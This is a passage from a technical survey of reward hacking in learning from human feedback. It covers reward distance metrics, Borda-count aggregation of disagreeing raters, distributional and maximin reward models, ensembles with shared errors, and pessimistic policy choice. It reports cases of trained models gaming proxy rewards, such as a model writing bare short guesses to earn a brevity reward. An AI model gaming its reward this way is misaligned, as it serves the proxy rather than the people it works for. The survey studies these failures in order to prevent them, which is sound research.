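Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Random and expert behaviour almost never reached the misleading spot, but a policy that maximizes Mirage heads for it.

Good coverage is often unavailable. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They found that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing, and proposed a more reliable variant with extra averaging terms. They did not build on STARC because its value-based maps require estimating a policy's value in every state, which can take about as much computation as the training that these distances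 are meant to avoid.

All of these experiments measured distances from a known true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest using the triangle inequality. Developers could put extra effort into building one stand-in that is within ε of the true reward, then measure each proxy's distance from the stand-in and add ε to get an upper bound on its distance from the true reward. This saves work when there are many proxies, but developers still have to establish ε.

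#### Radii derived from theory

We could try to derive the radius, rather than measure it, from assumptions about how the feedback arises. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate quantify the harm that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can do. If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the usual models cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5.

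The discount factor matters so much because shaping is harmless only at the discount factor it was built for. If the demonstrator discounts at 0.9 and we assume 0.91, the demonstrations can't determine the shaping at 0.9, and at 0.91 that shaping leaves a remainder of −0.01 × Φ(s′) that doesn't cancel. The demonstrations don't limit the size of Φ, so this remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

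A guarantee of 0.5 allows an angle of 60°, and a cap of that radius is already useless for the cleaning robot. However, these are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid them, as long as the true reward is not ruled out.

#### Reward models for language models

Researchers seem to have made little use of these distances with language models so far. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends distance metrics for evaluation without training when the data include ground-truth rewards, which human comparisons do not provide. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language models' reward models only to say that researchers evaluate them with benchmarks.

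The calculation would be easy. For single responses, developers could subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, then correlate the results with the scores of a larger, trusted reward model. A correlation of 0.9 would mean a distance of 0.22 and an angle of 26°. But the trusted model is only a stand-in, and its distance from anyone's true reward is unknown.

The choice of responses is also a problem. Sampling them from the reference policy would avoid gibberish but miss the responses that training later favors. If training makes some response 1,000 times as likely as it was in the sample, K is at least 1,000, and EPIC's regret bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0001.

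## Disagreeing raters, hidden context and several criteria

A trusted reward model can stand in for the true reward only if a single true reward exists. When raters disagree, one may not exist, but developers usually still fit one reward to all their comparisons and train against it. Whom this proxy can harm depends on how the fit combines the raters' different rewards.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context if raters want different things. The rater's instruction is also hidden context if developers pool comparisons that some raters made for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The term also covers random lapses of judgment and circumstances missing from the data,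 such as the date.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant.

The value u(a, z) of a response a depends on the hidden context z. The data show only how often a beats another response b, meaning the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is higher than u(b, z), with ties counting half. Each z gives one member of the plausible set, but developers don't observe the members or how common each one is.

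### Fitting one reward is a form of voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, if raters compare all pairs equally often, there is unlimited data, and the reward model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is its average share of the votes against all the responses, where a comparison with itself counts as half.

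Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to the score r(y) of a response y improves the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Borda count of y = average over candidates y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The left side is the observed average win rate, and the right side is the win rate the model predicts. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

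The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of raters assign these values to three responses and always choose the one they value more.

| | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

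A has the highest average and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which gives B a higher Borda count than A. The fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. Switching from always choosing A to always choosing B therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the average return from 6 to 2.8.

The Borda count ignores how much the 60% care about getting A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It hurts the low-income students in the chatbot example, but a rule that follows the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

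The ranking also depends on which other responses the raters see. If nobody had seen C, A would have ranked above B. If the sample had also contained two near-copies of A, A would again have come first, by 0.54 to 0.52. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies are common in generated text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40, and their favorite, A, would win.

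A Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average value if, roughly, the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Without such an assumption, no method that uses only these comparisons can always recover the ranking. Suppose every rater values response A at 0. In one population, half of the raters value response B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so the data are identical, but B is better than A on average only in the first. Any proxy that ranks either response above the other is therefore hackable for one of these two averages.

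### Who loses when the score rises

When each reward in the plausible set represents a person, a proxy is hackable for some member if switching policies can raise the proxy's return while making at least one person worse off. It is unanimously hackable if a single switch can raise the proxy's return while making everyone worse off.

In the table above, switching from A to B harms the first group, which has 60% of the raters, and benefits the other two. No switch that raises the proxy return harms all three groups, because a non-negative weighted sum of their rewards is never unanimously hackable. Apart from a constant, the fitted reward is such a sum: 0.34 times the first group's reward plus 0.83 times the second group's. In this decomposition, the first group has less weight than the second, which has only 30% of the raters.

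#### A unanimous hack without disagreement

Pooling raters can make a proxy unanimously hackable even if the raters all rank policies identically. Suppose two equally common types of rater follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards (6, 1, 0) and (1.5, 0.25, 0) for responses A, B and C. The first reward is four times the second, so both types have the same ranking of policies, but the second type answers less consistently.

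With unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, the fitted reward is about (2.46, 0.54, 0). A is worth six times as much as B to both types of rater, but only about 4.5 times as much under the fitted reward. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens for large differences, so averaging the choices of consistent and inconsistent raters shrinks large differences more than small ones.

| Policy | Fitted reward | First type | Second type |
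|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% of the time, otherwise C | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| always B | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return but leaves both types worse off. The raters share a single true reward, up to scale, and the hack comes entirely from treating them as equally consistent.

#### Reward models with shared weights

If each response can have its own score, the fit never reverses the order of two single responses that all raters rank the same way. This guarantee fails for real reward models, which score every response with the same parameters. Suppose a reward model adds up two weighted features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has neither. The fit in the example gives the features weights of 2.46 and 0.54. A new response with 0.2 of the first feature and none of the second scores 0.49, below B's 0.54, although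 both types of rater prefer it to B.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that linear reward models can reverse a unanimous preference even when every rater has compared every pair. They explain that a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. If most comparisons depend on other features, the best overall fit may rank a pair in the opposite order from the one every rater chose.

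The same can happen if the "raters" are principles. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter. One voter prefers the more helpful response and another the less toxic one, but a fitted reward can favor a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. They suggest choosing the comparison data to prevent this.

### Learning a distribution of scores

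Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores. One version outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In training, the predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is the chance that a score drawn from a's distribution exceeds one drawn from b's. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, so it doesn't have to shrink as the data grow.

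They tested the method on a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Half of the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In the original data, the prompts revealed which criterion applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness half asked for something harmful, so they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions in the table score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution of plausible scores, so a response scores well only if nearly all of them are high.

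| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| bell curve | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| bell curve, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| ten scores | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| ten scores, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

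The cautious model with ten scores rated the harmful response higher about half as often as the standard model did, and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when judged by their mean scores. The experiment tested only how the reward models ranked responses and did not train a chatbot against them.

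The distributions also showed that the data mixed two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. In the bell-curve model, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all labels were for helpfulness and 77% when all were for harmlessness, but only 53% when the labels were mixed.

The method doesn't recover the members of the plausible set, because it draws the scores of two responses independently. Suppose that, for each of two responses A and B, half of the raters value it at 10 and the other half at 0. If the same people like both responses, flipping a coin between A and B still gives half of the raters 0. If different people like each one, the coin flip gives everyone 5 on average. Both cases produce the same even vote and can have the same score distributions. A low percentile is therefore a sign that somebody may object to a response, but it doesn't identify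 who would lose from a switch.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to recover each group's reward. Their method needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, and how many groups to look for. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It then trains the language model to maximize

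(the lowest expected reward of any group) − β × (a penalty for leaving the reference policy).

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest return under the current policy and takes a training step on that group's reward. If the group rewards are correct and training finds the optimum, no policy with the same penalty gives the worst-off group a higher return. The objective doesn't limit how much return the other groups lose as a result.

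If we ignore the penalty, the maximin policy for the table of three groups always gives C. C has the lowest average value and the lowest Borda count, but it guarantees everyone a value of 2, and every other policy is worse for the 10% group. Ranking by average value would select A, and ranking by Borda count would select B. As in the earlier discussions of worst-case return, the maximin policy also depends on measuring every group's value from a common zero. If we instead measure each group's value from its own worst response, the maximin policy gives A 20% of the time and C 80%.

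Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a single fitted reward must be from one group's reward. The bound grows as the group becomes more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They call the result an impossibility theorem, but it only rules out serving every group's reward perfectly, not finding an acceptable compromise.

In their experiments, GPT-4 imitated two groups of raters. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model correctly predicted 72% of the first group's choices but only 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

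They then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model, and counted how often GPT-4, judging by each group's criteria in turn, preferred its responses to those of the untrained model. The next table gives the results for one of their three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

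In the other two pairs, maximin also did better for both groups than either of these single-reward baselines. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The simulated raters were also designed to form two sharply different groups, and the method was given the number of groups. Real raters may not form groups at all. When Aouad and colleagues applied the same grouping method to their 200 simulated people, two groups gave a better estimate of the average reward than one, but three or five made the estimate worse again.

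### Following the majority to find the average

The Sign Estimator of Aouad and colleagues doesn't require identifying the raters. It replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a count of how often the reward ranks a pair differently from the rater. With enough data, the best fit follows the majority on each pair as far as a single ranking can.

The majority and the average agree if the population is symmetric, meaning that for every type of person who deviates from the average reward in one direction, an equally common type deviates by the same amount in the opposite direction. Under this assumption, Aouad and colleagues prove that the estimator ranks all responses by their average value. (The published assumption applies to each response separately, but the proof also needs symmetry for the difference between any two responses.)

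The standard fit can go wrong even in a symmetric population. Aouad and colleagues show that if the differences between compared responses are normally distributed, the standard fit is a weighted average of people's rewards. A person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people who are nearly certain of their answers get almost no weight. The weights are positive, which rules out unanimous hacks. The example with two types of rater and three responses doesn't meet this normality assumption, so the result doesn't rule out unanimous hacks there.

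Symmetry is a strong assumption. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response to the alternative by 1, and 30% prefer the alternative by 10. The alternative is better on average, by 2.3, but the response gets about 51% of the votes. Aouad and colleagues use this kind of population to show that the standard method can choose wrongly. The Sign Estimator also chooses wrongly here, because it follows the majority vote. It would not help the low-income students in the chatbot example either.

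The estimator's guarantee is also weaker for general reward models than for linear ones. For linear models, it recovers the direction of the average reward if the comparisons are varied enough, so the result is equivalent to the average and unhackable in expectation. For general models, it recovers only the ranking of single responses. The rewards (0, 1.5, 2) and (0, 0.5, 2) rank three responses the same way but rank some gambles over them differently, so a correct ranking of responses doesn't prevent hacks by policies that randomize.

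The error in the estimated direction shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Minimizing the count of disagreements exactly is also computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation. In their simulation, the estimator came closer to the average reward than either the standard method or the grouping method, even though the population was not symmetric.

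### Noise, error and real disagreement

Suppose 82% of votes favor one response over another. All raters may share one reward that scores the first response 1.5 higher, with the split in votes coming from Bradley-Terry noise. Alternatively, 82% of raters may firmly prefer the first response and 18% the second. In the first case, a proxy that ranks the first response higher is right about this pair for everyone. In the second, a proxy that ranks either response above the other harms someone.

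We can distinguish the two cases by asking each rater twice. If everyone shares the noisy reward, a rater gives the same answer both times with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70. If the preferences are firm, the answers always match. Raters may remember their first answer, so it helps to ask about a similar pair instead of the same one. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and strongly split. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify how common each type of rater is.

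Forcing raters to choose also hides cases where they have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to responses with no preference behind them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends richer feedback, such as comparing three responses at a time, because two-way choices can mix up the preferences of different groups. Response times also give some information about how strong a preference is.

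Errors are harder to identify. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict each other logically and treats the remaining variation as real. For example, two raters may agree that one response is good but disagree about whether a second is normal or bad. But many mistakes are consistent. A rater who always falls for confident false answers will give labels as consistent as those of a rater who values confidence.

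Agreement isn't a safe test of correctness either. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that methods which estimate raters' competence from how often they agree with others can discard the valid judgments of minorities. Its model is designed to filter out careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. This still leaves mistakes that a whole group shares. To detect those, we need evidence beyond the comparisons, such as whether raters change their answers after learning that a response is false. If they do, their earlier answers don't justify adding another reward to the plausible set, but if they understand the facts and still disagree, the set should include their reward.

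### Several criteria with unknown weights

A plausible set can also consist of different weightings of the same criteria. Everyone may agree that an answer should be correct and short but disagree on how much each matters. *Multi-Reward Hacking*, discussed earlier, studies this setting. Li and colleagues count a switch as a hack only if it ends at a policy that maximizes the combined reward.

#### When equal treatment is a hack

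In their two-action model, an answer satisfies both criteria with probability η, whichever action is chosen. In the remaining cases, aiming for correctness produces a correct answer with probability ρ, the primary success rate.

| | Aim for brevity | Aim for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| probability of a correct answer | η | η + (1 − η)ρ |
| probability of a short answer | 1 | η |

If the combined reward is the plain sum, aiming for brevity earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more than aiming for correctness, which is a positive amount whenever η and ρ are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of a common training method converges to aiming for brevity from any starting policy, even one that almost always aims for correctness.

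Now let the true reward give correctness the weight w_P and brevity a smaller weight w_A. Aiming for correctness then has the higher true return by

(1 − η)(ρ × w_P − w_A).

The trained policy is therefore a hack exactly when ρ × w_P > w_A. The probability η affects the size of the loss but not whether there is one. If the weights add up to 1, the condition becomes w_P > 1/(1 + ρ). The last column of the next table treats every correctness weight between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely.

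| Primary success rate ρ | Hack if correctness has a weight above | Probability of a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 33% |

The same trained policy can thus be a hack on easy problems and acceptable on hard ones, because a guaranteed short answer is better when trying for a correct one rarely succeeds. If the plausible weights on correctness run from 0.6 to 0.9, switching from correctness to brevity is a unanimous hack at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, it is a hack only for weights above 0.67, and at ρ = 0.2 only for weights above 0.83.

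#### Training results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves within four attempts.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| correctness + brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
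| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

With the plain sum, the model learned to write a bare guess. It still solved more problems than the untrained model, so we would miss the failure if we compared only those two. We see it only when we compare the result with what training could have achieved.

Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't help here, partly because the training method scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If none of eight answers is correct and only one is short, the short answer scores √7, or about 2.65, whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. The weight therefore has no effect on problems that the model can't yet solve.

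The last row of the table shows their own method, which gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. In the two-action model, training on this reward produces a policy that aims for correctness whenever ρ is above zero. That policy is the better one if ρ × w_P > w_A and the worse one if the inequality is reversed, so the method gives no protection if the true weights fall in the second case.

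Li and colleagues briefly train the language model on each criterion alone and give priority to the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. They also leave open what to do when no criterion deserves priority. If the criteria were the rewards of two groups of people, giving one priority would mean considering the other group's wishes only after the first group had got what it wanted.

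## Training a policy against the whole set

Li and colleagues give one criterion priority, so they decide before training which plausible reward counts most. We could instead keep the whole set and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across it. Even if a proxy is hackable for some reward in the set, the policy it produces may harm nobody, so we have to judge the policy separately, and the result depends on what we compare it with.

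### Three worst cases

Let U be the plausible set and π₀ a reference policy, such as a language model before training on feedback. We can choose a policy π in at least three ways:

- **Maximin return** makes the lowest J_R(π) over all R in U as high as possible.
- **Maximin improvement** does the same for J_R(π) − J_R(π₀).
- **Minimax regret**, the rule that Lazzati and Metelli use, makes the highest regret over all R in U as low as possible.

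Each rule subtracts a baseline from the policy's return under each reward, then takes the minimum over the rewards in the set. The baseline is zero for the first rule, the reference policy's return for the second, and the best possible return for the third. In the next table, a language model can give five responses to a prompt, and the set contains two rewards.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Lowest return | Lowest improvement | Highest regret |
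|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | **1** | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | **4** | 0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | −1 | **2** |
| D | 8 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 5 |

Maximin return selects B, maximin improvement selects A, and minimax regret selects C. Randomizing between responses doesn't improve on any of these choices.

Only A raises the return under both rewards. If r₁ and r₂ belong to two people, switching from the reference to C lowers the second person's return by 1. Maximin improvement rules out such losses because the reference policy has an improvement of zero under every reward, so the rule never selects a policy whose worst-case improvement is negative.

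Adding a constant to one reward can change the choice under maximin return, but not under the other two rules, where the constant also enters the baseline and cancels. Maximin return selects C if we add 3 to every value of r₂ and A if we subtract 4. All three rules still require the rewards to be on a common scale. For example, multiplying r₂ by ten changes the minimax-regret choice among single responses from C to A.

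Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret because it penalizes a policy for a low return only if another policy does better under the same reward. Suppose we add a third reward that gives D −9.9 and every other policy −10. Maximin return now selects D for an extra 0.1 under this reward, even though D's return is 4 lower under r₂. Minimax regret still selects C.

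Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin return, which needs just two linear programs. Regan and Boutilier first find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over a short list of rewards, then search the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is higher than the policy's regret under every reward on the list, they add the new reward and repeat. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) extends minimax regret to environments with uncertain transitions, but its method is exact only if the uncertainties in different states are independent.

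### The entropic worst case

All three rules ignore how probable each reward is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution p over the reward r of a response. An adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q but pays for the change. The response's effective reward is

the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p).

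Here KL(Q‖p) is the average of log(Q/p) under Q, which is zero if Q equals p and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price. We can find the minimum in three steps:

1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives Q(r) = p(r) × e^{−r/β} / Z, where Z = E_p[e^{−r/β}]. The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards.
2. Then log(Q/p) = −r/β − log Z, so the adversary's payment is β × KL(Q‖p) = −E_Q[r] − β log Z.
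3. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term and leaves −β log Z.

The entropic worst-case reward is therefore

−β log E_p[e^{−r/β}].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[e^{−r/β}] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the penalty for deviating from the reference policy, so there is no extra parameter to tune. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since distrusting the reward model is different from wanting to stay close to the reference policy.

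They also derive an optimistic version by treating e^{r/β} as the probability that a response counts as optimal and averaging it over p. This gives β log E_p[e^{r/β}], or μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case, which favors responses whose rewards are more uncertain. Suppose one response has a certain reward of 1, another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 0.25. The second response's effective reward is 0.7 under the pessimistic formula and 1.7 under the optimistic one, so the two formulas rank the responses differently.

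Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify the deduction or the bonus. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy that maximizes expected return minus the usual penalty uses the mean reward, 1.2. The deduction comes from assuming an adversary, and the bonus comes from the assumed link between reward and optimality.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. They illustrate the formula with ten imagined reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 1 and the two give it −1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

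| β | Entropic worst case | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

As β grows, the entropic reward approaches the mean, and as β falls to zero it approaches the lowest score, −1. The normal approximation has no such floor, and at β = 0.1 it falls well below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five scores, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

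This adversary chooses a reward for each response separately, which makes it more pessimistic than a worst case over whole rewards. Suppose r₁ gives responses A, B and C the values 1, 0 and 0.3, and r₂ gives them 0, 1 and 0.3. The lowest values are 0, 0 and 0.3, which together form a reward that isn't in the set. A policy trained on them always gives C, even though choosing A or B with equal probability would average 0.5 under both r₁ and r₂.

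### Ensembles as an estimated set

Developers can train several reward models on the same human comparisons and treat this ensemble as a sample of the plausible set, because nobody can list all the rewards that fit those comparisons.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five reward models from one pretrained model, varying only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, and in some runs they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues later showed that the first two are the limits of the entropic reward, and that the third is the entropic reward when the scores are normally distributed.

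They first used the scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward still peaked and then fell when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for leaving the reference policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

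#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

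Ensembles were more useful when their reward models were pretrained separately. On a summarization task with the largest models, summaries selected from several samples using a single reward model beat the untrained policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with one pretrained separately. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked as well as more cautious rules for combining them, or better, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

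Five kinds of hacking persisted even when the reward models were pretrained separately. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. A summarizer trained on human preferences wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the source. One trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves the policy into regions far from the data, where all the reward models can make the same mistake.

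The mean of an ensemble is a non-negative weighted sum of its members, so it is never unanimously hackable with respect to them. This guarantee covers only the rewards in the estimated set. If all five members overrate long summaries and people don't, the true reward may not be any weighted average of the members.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every member of an ensemble. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If we add any function to the quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether an ensemble overrates long summaries or long summaries really are better. Disagreement between members doesn't settle this, because it measures only the errors they don't share.

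Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding members. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.67 independent ones, a hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage from picking the highest-scoring of K responses. If the mean error is normally distributed with variance v, the chosen response falls short of the best one by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. Going from 10 responses to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.7.

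Detecting an error that all the ensemble's members share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A stronger judge helps, but noise in its scores looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge, avoid this problem.

Using different model families doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics using the average judgment of four models from different developers, including the one being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead adds a separate pessimism score when choosing among responses. In its case study, this score identified responses that had earned high rewards through spurious correlations.

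### Feedback that shrinks the set

Developers can also ask for more feedback during training and remove the rewards that don't fit it. Regan and Boutilier start with an upper and a lower bound on the reward of each state-action pair, then ask questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so that either answer halves the interval.

They choose each question by comparing the minimax-regret policy with the policy that would beat it by the most under the worst-case reward. They ask about a pair that one of these policies visits often and whose reward is still uncertain. In 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, the worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals still had 68% of their original total length, because most of the remaining uncertainty did not affect which policy was best. A simpler method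 that always halved the widest interval reduced the total length to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

A larger test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Worst-case regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. Questions based on the maximin policy covered 68% of the pairs and reduced regret less.

#### Repairing a proxy

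*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written proxy and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected proxy, and people compare its behavior with that of a reference policy. When the original proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the worse run's reward instead of raising the better run's, since hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high. When the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the method is biased toward leaving both rewards unchanged. Both biases weaken over time, in case the proxy has other kinds of errors.

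A theoretical variant tracks every policy that could still be optimal given the answers so far. If comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, it compares the two remaining policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. If return is a weighted sum of known features and people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound on average regret per round.

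The experiments used a simpler version, because finding all the policies that might be optimal is intractable in complex environments. The regret bound doesn't cover this version. The earlier guarantee, which compares the final policy with the reference policy, does cover it. However, that guarantee assumes noiseless answers based on regret, while the experiments simulated noisy answers based on return.

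The test environments simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, highway traffic and a robot watering tomatoes. After two corrections, the method did better than every alternative in three environments and tied with the best alternative in traffic. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative and outperformed the reference policy in all four. These results average only three runs per environment. In the insulin simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return, so the repair had not removed every opportunity for hacking.

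### What pessimism costs

One objection to pessimism is that it gives up reward whenever the worst case isn't the true one. In the table of five responses, maximin improvement selects A. If r₁ is true, A earns 1, while D would earn 8. The main reply is that this loss falls as the set shrinks. If feedback rules out r₂, the same rule selects D and gives up no reward.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues fit a reward function to human comparisons of trajectories and keep every reward function that fits the data nearly as well. They then choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy across this set. They need the reference policy because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward between trajectories.

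To see why the cost falls, let G_R(π) be the improvement of π over the reference under R. Let R\* be the true reward, which we assume is in the set, and let π̂ be the chosen policy. For any other policy π,

G_R\*(π̂) ≥ min over R of G_R(π̂) ≥ min over R of G_R(π).

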